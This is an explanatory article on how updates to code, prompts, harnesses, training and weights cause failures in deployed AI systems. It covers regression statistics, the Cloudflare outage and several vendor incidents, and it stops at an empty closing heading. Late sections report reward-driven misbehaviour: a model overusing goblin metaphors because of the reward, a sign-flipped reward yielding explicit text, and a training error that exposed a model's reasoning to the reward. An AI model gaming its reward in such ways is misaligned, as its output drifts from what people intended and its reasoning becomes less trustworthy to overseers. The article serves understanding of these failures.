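# Software updates and code changes as a cause of failures in deployed AI systems

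## What is an update to an AI system, and when has it caused a failure?

An update to an AI system is any change to its code, settings, prompts, rules, data pipeline or model weights after people have begun to use it. Developers make such changes all the time to fix bugs, add features, reword instructions or switch to a newer model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-source coding agents, programs in which a language model reads and edits software largely on its own, and found that they averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Any of those releases can break something that worked before. To show that an update caused a failure, somebody has to know what changed and what would have happened without the change, and both can be hard to find out in an AI system.

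### What can change

The best-known part of an AI system is the model, a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. An update may replace the weights entirely. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its programming interface while it moved the service behind that name to its newer V2.5 model. Training code produces the weights, so a change to that code doesn't affect users until someone trains the model again. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives the example of a team that corrects a data leak, in which an earlier bug in rescaling the inputs had let test information into training.

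Serving code runs the finished model on the company's machines. It picks each token, a word or piece of a word, using the probabilities the model computes. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, deployed new code for this step. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the consequences.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, manages its memory and runs its tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes how engineers changed the harness of the company's coding agent to clear old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. They also added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before every conversation, capping final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. In the settings, they lowered the default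 amount of reasoning from high to medium. None of these changes altered the model's weights, but users reported that Claude's answers had got worse.

System prompts in particular change a lot. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of such prompts, compares 12 dated versions that Anthropic published for its Claude Sonnet models and finds an average of 1,319 words added or removed between consecutive versions.

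Many products also have hand-written rules and filters. A bank might add a rule that blocks any reply containing a card number. Another part is the data pipeline, which collects and cleans the information the system learns from or works on. For example, a hospital changes its pipeline when it starts taking blood results from a second laboratory.

These parts often belong to different companies. A firm that builds a customer-service bot usually writes the harness and the system prompt but rents the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of rented models change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address customers use to reach the model. The firm's product can therefore change even when the firm has changed nothing. It is even less clear what counts as an update for agents that keep notes from earlier work. *Software Engineering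 for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes such stored knowledge among the things that maintenance can alter, but an agent may also add to its notes without anyone releasing a new version.

### Why people change it

Engineers usually sort changes by purpose. *Software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021), the final draft of the international standard on software maintenance, uses the term corrective maintenance for bug fixes, which repair problems that have been discovered. An additive change gives the product a new function. An adaptive change keeps the product usable when its surroundings change, such as when a new version of an operating system forces changes in the programs that run on it. The standard also has a category for preventive work, which removes faults before they show up in live use.

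Retraining doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the word describes how developers make a change, not why. A team may retrain a model to correct a bias, add a language, or keep up with new data. Unlike other updates, retraining makes changes that nobody writes line by line. A reviewer can read an edited rule and argue about it, but can't read the difference between the old and new weights in the same way.

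The categories describe what a change is meant to do, which is a poor guide to what it will do. A bug fix can cause a failure as readily as a new feature can, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that bug fixes made up roughly 30% of recorded code changes among the five coding agents.

### Faults, triggers and failures

Most of the terms used to describe these failures predate today's AI. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, which is a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure. They stressed that many errors never reach the user.

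A fault is a defect in the system, whether or not it has done any harm yet. A failure is wrong behaviour that reaches users or other systems. A dormant fault does nothing until a later change or input activates it. The trigger is the event that turns a fault into a failure. A regression is something that worked before an update and does not work after it. Rollback means returning the system to an earlier version.

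These definitions depend on what "correct" means. Avižienis and colleagues note that a program can meet its written specification and still fail if the specification poorly described what the program was for. Chatbots rarely have anything close to a complete specification, so users tend to judge them against their earlier behavior. That makes regressions easier to notice than faults that were there from the start.

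In an invented example, a British clinic runs an assistant that reads patients' emails and books appointments. The language model writes out the date the patient wants, and harness code turns it into a calendar entry. A programmer wrote that code two years ago to read dates in the American style, so it takes 03/04 to mean 4 March rather than 3 April. This caused no errors because the model always wrote the month as a word, as in "3 April". Then somebody adds an instruction to the system prompt to keep output shorter. The model begins to write 3 April as 03/04, and the clinic starts booking patients into the wrong month.

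The update triggered the wrong bookings, but the fault is in the date code, which is two years old. The new line in the prompt is harmless in itself, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. If the clinic rolls back the prompt, the wrong bookings will stop the same afternoon. But the fault will remain, and the errors will return if a newer model also writes dates in figures.

Something very similar happened at Anthropic. In December 2024, its engineers found that their serving code occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. According to Anthropic, the workaround had been hiding a different fault, a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The bug affected a shortcut for finding the most probable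 tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic rolled back the rewrite to remove the trigger, and worked separately with the compiler's team to fix the bug itself.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Under one definition, an update caused a failure if the failure would not have occurred at that time without the change. The clinic's wrong bookings meet this counterfactual test, so the update caused them.

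But the old date code passes the same test, because nobody would have gone into the wrong month if the programmer had put day and month in the right order. According to Avižienis and colleagues, failures often come from several faults that exist side by side. The test identifies a condition without which the failure would not have happened then, and there is usually more than one. It doesn't establish whether the update contained the mistake or who is to blame.

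The words "at that time" also matter. Suppose the clinic had already planned to switch in June to a model that writes dates in figures. The wrong bookings would then have started in June even without the prompt edit. The edit still caused a patient's wrong booking in March, but skipping it would only have delayed the wrong bookings by three months, which matters to a manager wondering whether the clinic would be safer with fewer updates.

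The test can also give the wrong result. If one release contains two edits, and either alone would make the model write dates in figures, removing only one changes nothing, so the test wrongly rules out both as causes. The sensible remedy is to apply the test to the release as a whole.

Nobody can rerun March without the edit, so people use substitutes. The best is an experiment that changes one part and keeps everything else the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. Any difference in results therefore had to come from the harness or from chance. They did this partly because users who notice a decline after a harness update typically blame the model. A staged release, which gives the update to a small share of users first, can provide a similar comparison in live use.

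Comparing the weeks before and after an update provides much weaker evidence. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compared reviewers' scores for a production agent from the two batches before each release with those from the two batches after it. The scores changed around the release dates, but the study treats this as a coincidence in timing, not as proof of an effect. For one release in April, the study could not use the change log to distinguish between three explanations. The release may have taken several batches to show its full effect, an unrecorded change may have reached users, or the people being interviewed may have changed.

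An AI system's behavior can change even when the team running it leaves its own software alone. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) notes that an identical harness on a rented model can behave differently if the provider changes the model, if the text-generation settings change, or if a tool or search returns different data. It suggests pinning the model version and those settings, recording what the tools return, and sending the system a fixed set of test prompts.

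Outsiders are worse placed to judge whether a failure would have happened without an update, because they may not be able to tell whether anything changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one in its safety documents, and only two kept a central list matching general product names to dated versions.

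### Failures that only look like regressions

Sometimes a system that nobody has updated starts to fail because the world has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley describe drift as a statistical change, after release, in the process that generates the data. The inputs, or the relation between inputs and right answers, then no longer match what the model learned from. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's payments will miss a scam invented this spring, and to the bank it will look as if the system has stopped working.

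Running the old version on today's inputs can show whether a failure came from an update or from drift in the inputs. If the old version also fails, the update did not cause the failure. This check is worth making even when a failure immediately follows an update, because drift is a common reason to retrain. Updates therefore tend to arrive when performance is already falling, and people can easily blame the newest one for the decline that prompted it.

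*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses "model drift" for both a provider's unannounced update and a shift in users' inputs. These are different causes of failure, because only the update changes the system.

Chance is harder to account for. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly a few minutes later. If two versions of a model each answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and each is asked once, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the old version gets it right and the new one gets it wrong, even though they are equally accurate on that question. If the new version is worse and answers correctly only half the time, there is still a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that a single comparison shows an improvement.

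Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's output, but they can't reliably eliminate it. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that Atil and colleagues tested five models under settings meant to make the output identical every time, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such settings also don't guarantee that the provider is still running the same version.

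Testers can separate reliable regressions from chance changes by asking each question many times. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times per question per model. They called a question reliably regressed only if the share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. They then simulated a tester who sees only one randomly chosen answer to each question from each model. Across the three possible upgrades, this tester would have seen 175 changes from right to wrong, which researchers call negative flips. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions. In another 26 the two models performed practically the same, 54 were too close to call, and in 8 the newer model was reliably better.

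Comparing single answers for a change from right to wrong also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions in the full data. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked a smaller open model, Llama 3, and its successor, Llama 3.1, each question ten times and found much the same. Single runs showed 329 apparent changes in either direction, of which 83 were noise, and missed 179 of the 425 real changes.

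People seldom get fifty answers to the same question from a live product. In both of Anthropic's incidents, its engineers at first had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

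## How often does a change to ordinary software introduce a new fault?

Ordinary software is easier to study than a chatbot because it usually gives the same answer to the same input and its developers keep a dated record of every edit. Researchers can use these records to count the changes that introduced faults, even years later. Published rates of faulty changes mostly fall between 2% and 25%, with higher rates for the hardest bugs and the largest changes. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers chose to count.

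### Faulty fixes in operating systems

In one of the best-known studies, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. They found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and had affected users. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a programmer's blog post about the study, almost half of the mistakes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

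A fix can be incorrect without adding a new fault. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a security fix may leave some of the original defects in place, repair them badly, or introduce new ones. The share of fixes that added a fault was therefore probably smaller than the share Yin and colleagues called incorrect.

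Concurrency bugs were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes for them were wrong. These bugs arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with one another. For example, two customers may try to buy the last seat on a flight. If both requests find the seat free before either one books it, the seat is sold twice. A programmer might fix this by making each request lock the seat record before using it. But if the payment code already locks the payment record first and then the seat record, one request can hold the seat record while waiting for the payment record, and another can hold the payment record while waiting for the seat record. Neither can continue. This is called a deadlock, and it may appear only when two requests arrive within the same few milliseconds.

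*VeriFix* (2025) cites earlier research in which nearly 70% of concurrency fixes were wrong on the first try. This may be compatible with the 39% figure, since first tries may include patches that developers corrected before release.

### Repairs that cause the next bug

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, looked for repairs that caused a further regression. They collected 1,579 regressions from 57 versions of Linux and linked them to commits, which are recorded sets of edits to a program. Of the 1,542 commits they found that had fixed a regression, 60 (3.9%) had also caused another one.

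One example involves a table that Intel graphics chips use to find their data in memory. A commit meant to get around startup failures with this table made some computers crash, because the software tried to use entries that didn't exist. The first repair restricted access to the valid range but used the wrong table size for an older chip. A second repair corrected the size check for that chip but introduced a third bug, which another commit fixed. One of the developers, Daniel Vetter, wrote that he would like to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The episode lasted 290 days from the first report.

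Of the 100 chains that Xiao and colleagues found, 95 contained two bugs and five contained three. The chains overlap because one bad commit can belong to several, and 24 of the chains came from one group of 14 linked bugs in the code that handles power and hardware settings. In one version of Linux, a bug on a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated regression, and chains accounted for 43.6% of all the time developers spent fixing regressions.

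The 3.9% is probably too low. The researchers first searched bug reports for any mention of the commit that caused the problem. If they found none, they traced the lines changed by the fix back to the commit that wrote them. This doesn't work for a fix that only adds lines, and they tried it only for fixes within a single file. They identified both the cause and the fix for 1,128 of the 1,579 regressions. A fix could also do harm that nobody reported as a regression, and the researchers would have counted that fix as harmless.

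### Small changes and large ones

Both of these studies looked at repairs. Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, instead examined changes of every kind, including new features, in part of the 5ESS telephone switching system. That part had nearly 2 million lines of code, and the data covered 72,258 changes to it. Each change consisted of everything that one request had altered in one file. They counted a change as bad if a later bug fix altered the same lines.

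One study tested an unnamed industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. By its measure, less than 4% were. Adding a single line caused an error about 2% of the time, and modifying one did so nearly 5% of the time. Changes of more than 500 lines had a close to 50% chance of causing at least one error, but about 95% of all changes affected fewer than 50 lines.

These figures show that larger changes are more likely to contain an error, but not that splitting a large change into small ones makes it safer. At 4% each, 500 one-line changes would include 20 bad ones on average, which is no clear improvement on one large change with an even chance of containing an error. Small changes may still be safer for other reasons, such as being easier to review or undo. Purushothaman and Perry suggest that the project's careful code inspections may explain why the one-line rate was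 so far below the expert's 50%.

They found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused errors. A later journal version, *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (2005), repeats the finding for deletions of up to ten lines. However, their method is poorly suited to catching bad deletions, because it depends on a later fix altering the same lines, and deleted lines are no longer there to alter.

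The paper also reports that nearly 40% of bug fixes introduced further bugs. This figure is much less reliable than the others because Purushothaman and Perry calculated it only from lines changed more than once, which leaves out every fix that worked and that nobody changed again.

### The estimates of Brooks and Jones

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that repairing a defect has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another. Programmers still cite this estimate, but Brooks gave no measurements to support it, so it is best read as the judgment of an experienced manager of one very large project.

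The other estimate comes from Capers Jones, a consultant who spent decades gathering figures from software projects. *Incorrect bug fixes* quotes his article *Geriatric Issues of Aging Software*, according to which roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and more than 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. The wording suggests that the figures come from actual counts, but readers can't check them from the quoted passage because it doesn't give the number of repairs, the companies they came from or how long anyone watched for new defects.

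Later measurements suggest that Jones's range is plausible and that the top of Brooks's range is too high for an ordinary fix. But neither estimate adds much evidence of its own, so a manager who wants a number would do better to start with the figures from Yin and colleagues or the team's own records.

### Why fixes go wrong

Yin and colleagues found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before, and that reviewers often lacked the necessary knowledge too. This fits the common advice to leave difficult repairs to whoever knows the code best, but it doesn't show that newcomers make more mistakes without their share of the correct fixes. If that were also 27%, their error rate would be the same as other developers'.

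Time pressure makes a fix more likely to introduce a new fault. The blog post describes developers who must fix a bug too quickly to think about how the repair will interact with the rest of the system, and testers who don't have time to rerun the full set of tests. But users continue to suffer from the bug until it is fixed, so a hasty fix is sometimes the right choice even at a 20% risk of a new fault.

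Many repairs are also incomplete. A developer fixing one bug may not look for the same mistake elsewhere. For example, a developer might correct the price calculation on a shop's checkout page but forget that the refund page contains a copy of the same code. The reported problem disappears, but customers still get the wrong refunds. Testing is often just as narrow. *VeriFix* notes that developers and automatic tools usually test a concurrency patch only with the inputs that exposed the original bug. It describes one incorrect patch that went unnoticed for two years.

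Side effects are hard to foresee when a program runs in many different settings. A Linux developer can't test every fix on every laptop, graphics card and chip that Linux supports. Xiao and colleagues found that 85.8% of the bugs on their chains involved device drivers, power management or other code close to the hardware. They blame a shortage of tests that cover the changed code.

In 71% of the chains, the first bug was the most difficult to fix. A bad repair may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the bug than to the person who tried to fix it.

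### Why the published rates differ

The three main studies asked different questions, so it would be a mistake to average their answers.

| Study | Changes counted | What made a change bad | Share that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Fixes for bugs found after release in four operating systems | The fix was incorrect and affected users | 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Fixes for regressions in Linux | The fix caused another recorded regression | 3.9% |
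| Purushothaman and Perry | One-line changes of any kind in telephone switching software | A later bug fix altered the same line | Under 4% |

The first two rows both include Linux, but their rates differ by a factor of four or more. Yin and colleagues counted every kind of incorrect fix, while Xiao and colleagues counted only those that led to another regression in their own collection, and could trace only some of them.

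The fault rate also depends on what counts as one change. If a repair touches five files and gets one of them wrong, counting the whole repair as one change gives a rate of 100%. Purushothaman and Perry would record five changes, one of them bad, for a rate of 20%.

It is difficult to link a fault to the change that caused it. Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*, explain that fixes are fairly easy to find in a project's records, but a fix doesn't show which earlier change introduced the bug. Researchers have to infer this, usually from the lines or files that the two changes share, and they can easily pick the wrong change. For example, if someone edits a line that is already faulty and a later fix repairs it, the edit appears to have introduced the fault.

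The measured rate of new faults can depend heavily on how strictly researchers check that a later bug fix repaired the earlier change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined pull requests written by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change that a project can accept, or "merge", into its code. Of 4,505 merged requests, 22.9% had a bug fix within 30 days that touched at least one of the same files. The researchers then checked whether each fix actually repaired the earlier change. Two of them labeled a sample by hand, and a language model that they had checked against human judgments labeled the rest. Only 4.5% of the merged requests had a fix that repaired them, so counting every fix that touched the same files would have given a rate about five times as high.

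Even the stricter figure excludes some repairs, such as those made in a different file or after the thirtieth day. Researchers will find more faults in a change the longer they watch it and the more people use the software.

### What a given rate adds up to

Suppose that each fix has a chance q of introducing one new fault. On average, 100 fixes then create 100q new faults. Fixing those creates 100q² more, and so on:

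100 + 100q + 100q² + 100q³ + … = 100 / (1 − q)

With q = 0.07, Jones's figure for ordinary programs, the original 100 fixes lead to a total of about 107.5. With q = 0.2, the total is 125. The first 100 fixes cause 20 new faults, repairing those causes 4 more, and later rounds add about one. At the top of Brooks's range (q = 0.5), the total would be 200. As q approaches 1, the total grows without limit, and a team could spend all its time fixing faults introduced by its earlier fixes.

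The formula holds only if somebody finds and fixes every new fault, each repair removes the fault it was meant to fix, and q stays the same, on average, from one round of repairs to the next. The Linux data are compatible with a constant q. Five of the 100 chains reached a third bug, which is close to the 3.9% of regression fixes that caused a further regression. But the chains overlap too much to test this properly, and q is surely higher for concurrency bugs and hardware code than for a spelling mistake in a menu.

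The least realistic requirement is that people find every fault. Suppose q is 0.2 but users and testers notice only half of the new faults. The team will then make about 111 fixes instead of 125, and about 11 faults will remain. The team's records will look better even though the software is worse. Some of the remaining faults may stay dormant until a later update triggers them.

An average can also make the risk of a particular release sound smaller than it is. If q = 0.07 and fixes introduce faults independently, a release with ten fixes has a 52% chance of containing at least one new fault (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Most of these faults will be minor, but if a team releases ten fixes a week and never hears of a problem, its monitoring is probably missing some faults.

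### Has AI-written code changed the rate?

The older figures are all for code that people wrote. AI agents now write a great deal of code. Several studies from 2026 try to connect individual AI-written changes to later repairs, but their results conflict.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide the most careful comparison of code changes by AI agents and humans. They studied popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025 and applied the same 30-day test to both groups. A verified fix followed 74 of 2,012 merged requests from agents (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 from humans (2.34%). Because projects differ in how carefully they review code and how quickly they repair it, the researchers also compared agents and humans within the same project. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true odds could be anywhere from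 slightly higher to more than double.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes (edits that could stop other code from working with the edited part) in 3.45% of the agents' patches and 7.40% of the humans'.

Differences in the kind of work may explain much of this. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents most often worked on documentation, updates to outside software packages, and tests. Rewriting a help page is unlikely to break anything. If people keep the hard problems for themselves, their changes will look riskier than agents' changes even if both are equally careful.

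*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) surveys 180 million public code repositories and checks which commit came just before each human bug fix in the same file. If AI commits caused bugs at the average rate, their share of these preceding commits should roughly match their share of all commits in the project. For the agent Claude Code, the first share was a third of the second, and for two other agents the ratios were 0.38 and 0.56. The paper treats this as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

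That inference has a serious problem, because the comparison includes only bug fixes by humans. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of verified fixes to agents' work came from the same agent. If agents fix most of their own mistakes, counting only human fixes will miss most of the evidence. The survey also found that developers reversed commits by one of the agents, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits.

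Counting later bug fixes can make AI-written code look worse than it is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines pull requests at one company. Within a week of an AI-labeled request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, which faulty code would not explain. People who used AI were busier. When the study compared the two effects directly, the difference was 0.3 points and could easily have been chance.

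The same problem is less severe in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, because they checked that each fix repaired the particular change. But a project where agents are active may still find and repair faults sooner, so that more of the repairs fall within 30 days. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also finds that commits with AI-written code are slightly more likely to need a follow-up fix, even though they tend to be smaller. A minority of commits with repeated repairs accounts for most of this effect.

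Code changes written by AI agents in 2025 probably needed somewhat more repairs than comparable changes written by people. This difference is much smaller than the difference between a one-line edit and a 500-line one. Developers now use much stronger agents than those in the 2025 data but also give them harder tasks, so the current repair rate could be higher or lower.

Companies that sell programming tools also survey developers about whether AI-written code causes more bugs. These surveys can show what worries programmers, but measuring the rate of new faults requires counting changes and checking what happened to each one. The number of changes matters too. If agents let a team make twice as many changes and the rate of faults per change stays the same, the team will introduce twice as many faults.

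## Why can a small change have a large effect in an AI system?

Purushothaman and Perry found that long edits to telephone software were more likely than short ones to contain an error. They did not measure how much damage each error did, and a very short edit can cause a lot of damage. In AI systems, this happens for four main reasons: the parts of a learned model depend on one another, the software around it relies on assumptions nobody wrote down, training optimizes whatever score the code computes, and most users get the same version.

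### Learned parts depend on one another

A machine learning model makes predictions from features, which are measured traits such as the length of an email or the time of a payment. Training decides how much weight each feature gets. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to argue that these weights are entangled, so a change in one feature's values may change the weights of all the others. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect, as can changing a training setting or the way data is selected. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

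Suppose a food delivery app predicts how late an order will be from the number of orders in the kitchen's queue and the number of couriers waiting outside. The developers scale both features to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.8, because couriers pile up when the kitchen falls behind. But only the queue causes delays, and each unit of it adds 10 minutes. The best weights for the queue (w₁) and the couriers (w₂) satisfy two equations:

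w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 10

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 8

The left sides reflect how the two features vary together, and the right sides reflect how closely each one varies with the delay. The solution is w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0, so the courier feature has no effect on the model's prediction.

Now an update to the app adds random errors to the queue count that are as large as the count's normal variation. This doubles the variance of the count, so the first equation becomes 2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 10. Retraining then gives weights of about 2.6 for the queue and 5.9 for the couriers. The courier count now has more than twice the weight of the queue count, although the update did not change how couriers are counted.

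The developers were right to retrain. If nothing else affects the delay, the new weights give a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the old weights on the noisy count. But if the company asks couriers to wait around the corner and the courier count falls by two units, the retrained model's predicted delay falls by about 12 minutes, even though the kitchen is no faster. With the original weights, moving the couriers would not have changed the prediction.

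Correcting a bad input can also cause a failure. If the queue counter had always counted every order twice, the model would have learned to add half as many minutes per counted order. An engineer who then fixed the counter without retraining the model would halve the delay it predicts from a given queue. Sculley and colleagues warn about silent corrections of this kind, which are easy to make when one team owns the input and another owns the model. Other teams may also feed the model's predictions into their own systems without telling its developers, who then can't know what a change to the model will affect.

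Replacing one model in a system with a more accurate one can make the whole system less accurate. For example, if three models vote on 100 cases and each gets a different ten wrong, the majority is always right, because no two models are wrong on the same case. If the developers then replace one of them with a model that gets only five cases wrong, but one of the two remaining models also gets those five wrong, the majority will be wrong on five cases.

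"Changing Anything Changes Everything" is an exaggeration. If the queue and the couriers were uncorrelated, the courier weight would have stayed at zero even with the noisier count. Sculley and colleagues don't measure how often entanglement causes trouble in practice.

A large language model uses the same weights for every kind of answer, so training it for one purpose can change its behavior elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained its models for partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The reward for the Nerdy style happened to be higher for metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that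 mentioned these creatures tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them, and that training later models on earlier models' answers could have reinforced it. The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread, though training a second model without the reward would have given better evidence. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

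### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Most of an AI product is ordinary software, and its parts depend on one another in undocumented ways. On 18 November 2025, one such dependency caused a worldwide outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions.

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Website owners can use the score to block bots. The model needs a file that lists its features. A database query produced a new copy of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine on its network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

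At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing database permissions. Users already had indirect access to a set of underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit. It was meant to improve security and reliability, in part by preventing one user's bad query from affecting others' queries.

The query that built the feature file retrieved the names of all the columns in a certain table, but did not specify which database the table was in. Before the change, this made no difference because the query had access to only one database. Afterwards, it also retrieved columns from the underlying copy of the table, so the results included duplicate rows.

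The software that read the file could handle at most 200 features, because it set aside memory for them in advance to save time. Cloudflare was using about 60, so the limit seemed generous. But the file with the duplicates had more than 200, so the extra rows must have outnumbered the original ones by more than two to one.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic, to a new one. The new proxy checked the limit but had no way to handle a file that exceeded it, so it crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. A shop that used the score to block bots would have turned away real shoppers. Customers on the old proxy whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

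Nobody had changed the model or the code in either proxy. The query contained a dormant fault, and the permission change triggered it. A reviewer looking only at the permission change would have had little reason to consider bot detection. Ten years earlier, Sculley and colleagues had recommended automatic checks on basic facts about a model's configuration, including the number of features. Such a check could have rejected the file before it left the system that made it.

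The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering. The database ran on many machines, and engineers were giving them the new permissions gradually. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file on an updated machine and a good file on any other. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside, describes how the same test of a service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Internal errors don't usually come and go like this, but an attacker can flood a network with traffic in waves.

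Cloudflare had recently seen a series of very large attacks of this kind. Its public status page also went down, even though it ran on another company's equipment. This was a coincidence, but some engineers suspected an attack on both. Once the engineers had updated every part of the database, all the new files were bad and the network stopped recovering.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28. The engineers first investigated a storage service that was responding slowly, and they spent more than two hours on diagnosis and temporary workarounds before concentrating, at 13:37, on restoring an earlier feature file. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Gradual rollout usually makes it easier to trace a failure to an update, but here it made it harder, because the engineers were changing the database gradually while the bad files went everywhere at once.

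### Training pursues whatever score the code computes

A mistake in training code can be worse than a similar mistake in ordinary code, because training searches for outputs that score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an example from an experiment at OpenAI.

The researchers wanted a language model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. They showed people four possible continuations at a time and asked them to pick the best. From these choices they trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which text people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce text with a high score:

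R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. The second term penalizes the model in training for moving away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can get high scores with strings of cheerful words that make no sense.

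During the project, somebody refactored the code, which means reorganizing it without intending to change what it does. The refactor introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. If the bug had simply reversed the whole formula, it would have given −r + β log(π/ρ), which favors text that the original model would hardly ever write. The result would have been gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The arithmetic that fits the researchers' description is that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty but not for the score:

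R = −r − β log(π/ρ)

Training with this formula rewards fluent English that people would hate. The researchers had told the people making the choices to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, so the reward model gave such text very low scores. Reversing the sign turned those into the best scores, and the model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

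Ziegler and colleagues note that this kind of training would ideally give each text a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β). An example with invented numbers shows how much the sign of r can matter. Suppose the original model writes something explicit once in 1,000 attempts, the reward model scores explicit text at −3 and everything else at 0, and β is 0.3. The trained model would then write explicit text about once in 22 million attempts with the correct sign, but in 96% of attempts with the wrong one.

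A reversed sign in an AI system's training code changes what the system searches for, and the search can turn a very rare output into the usual one. In a bank's software, the same mistake might cause the bank to charge customers interest instead of paying it. That would be serious, but the size of the error would depend on the customers' balances.

The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The people comparing the texts had no way to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving them something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

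More human feedback would not have corrected the model either. In some of the team's experiments, people kept rating new output during training. With the sign reversed, each honest low rating would have helped the reward model identify bad text more accurately, which would have helped the language model produce it. A graph of the score that the code was maximizing could have looked normal.

Companies train their products in a similar way to this research experiment, and errors in their training code can also go unnoticed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of a Claude model's written reasoning to the reward calculation. The error also affected two other models.

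### Every copy has the same fault

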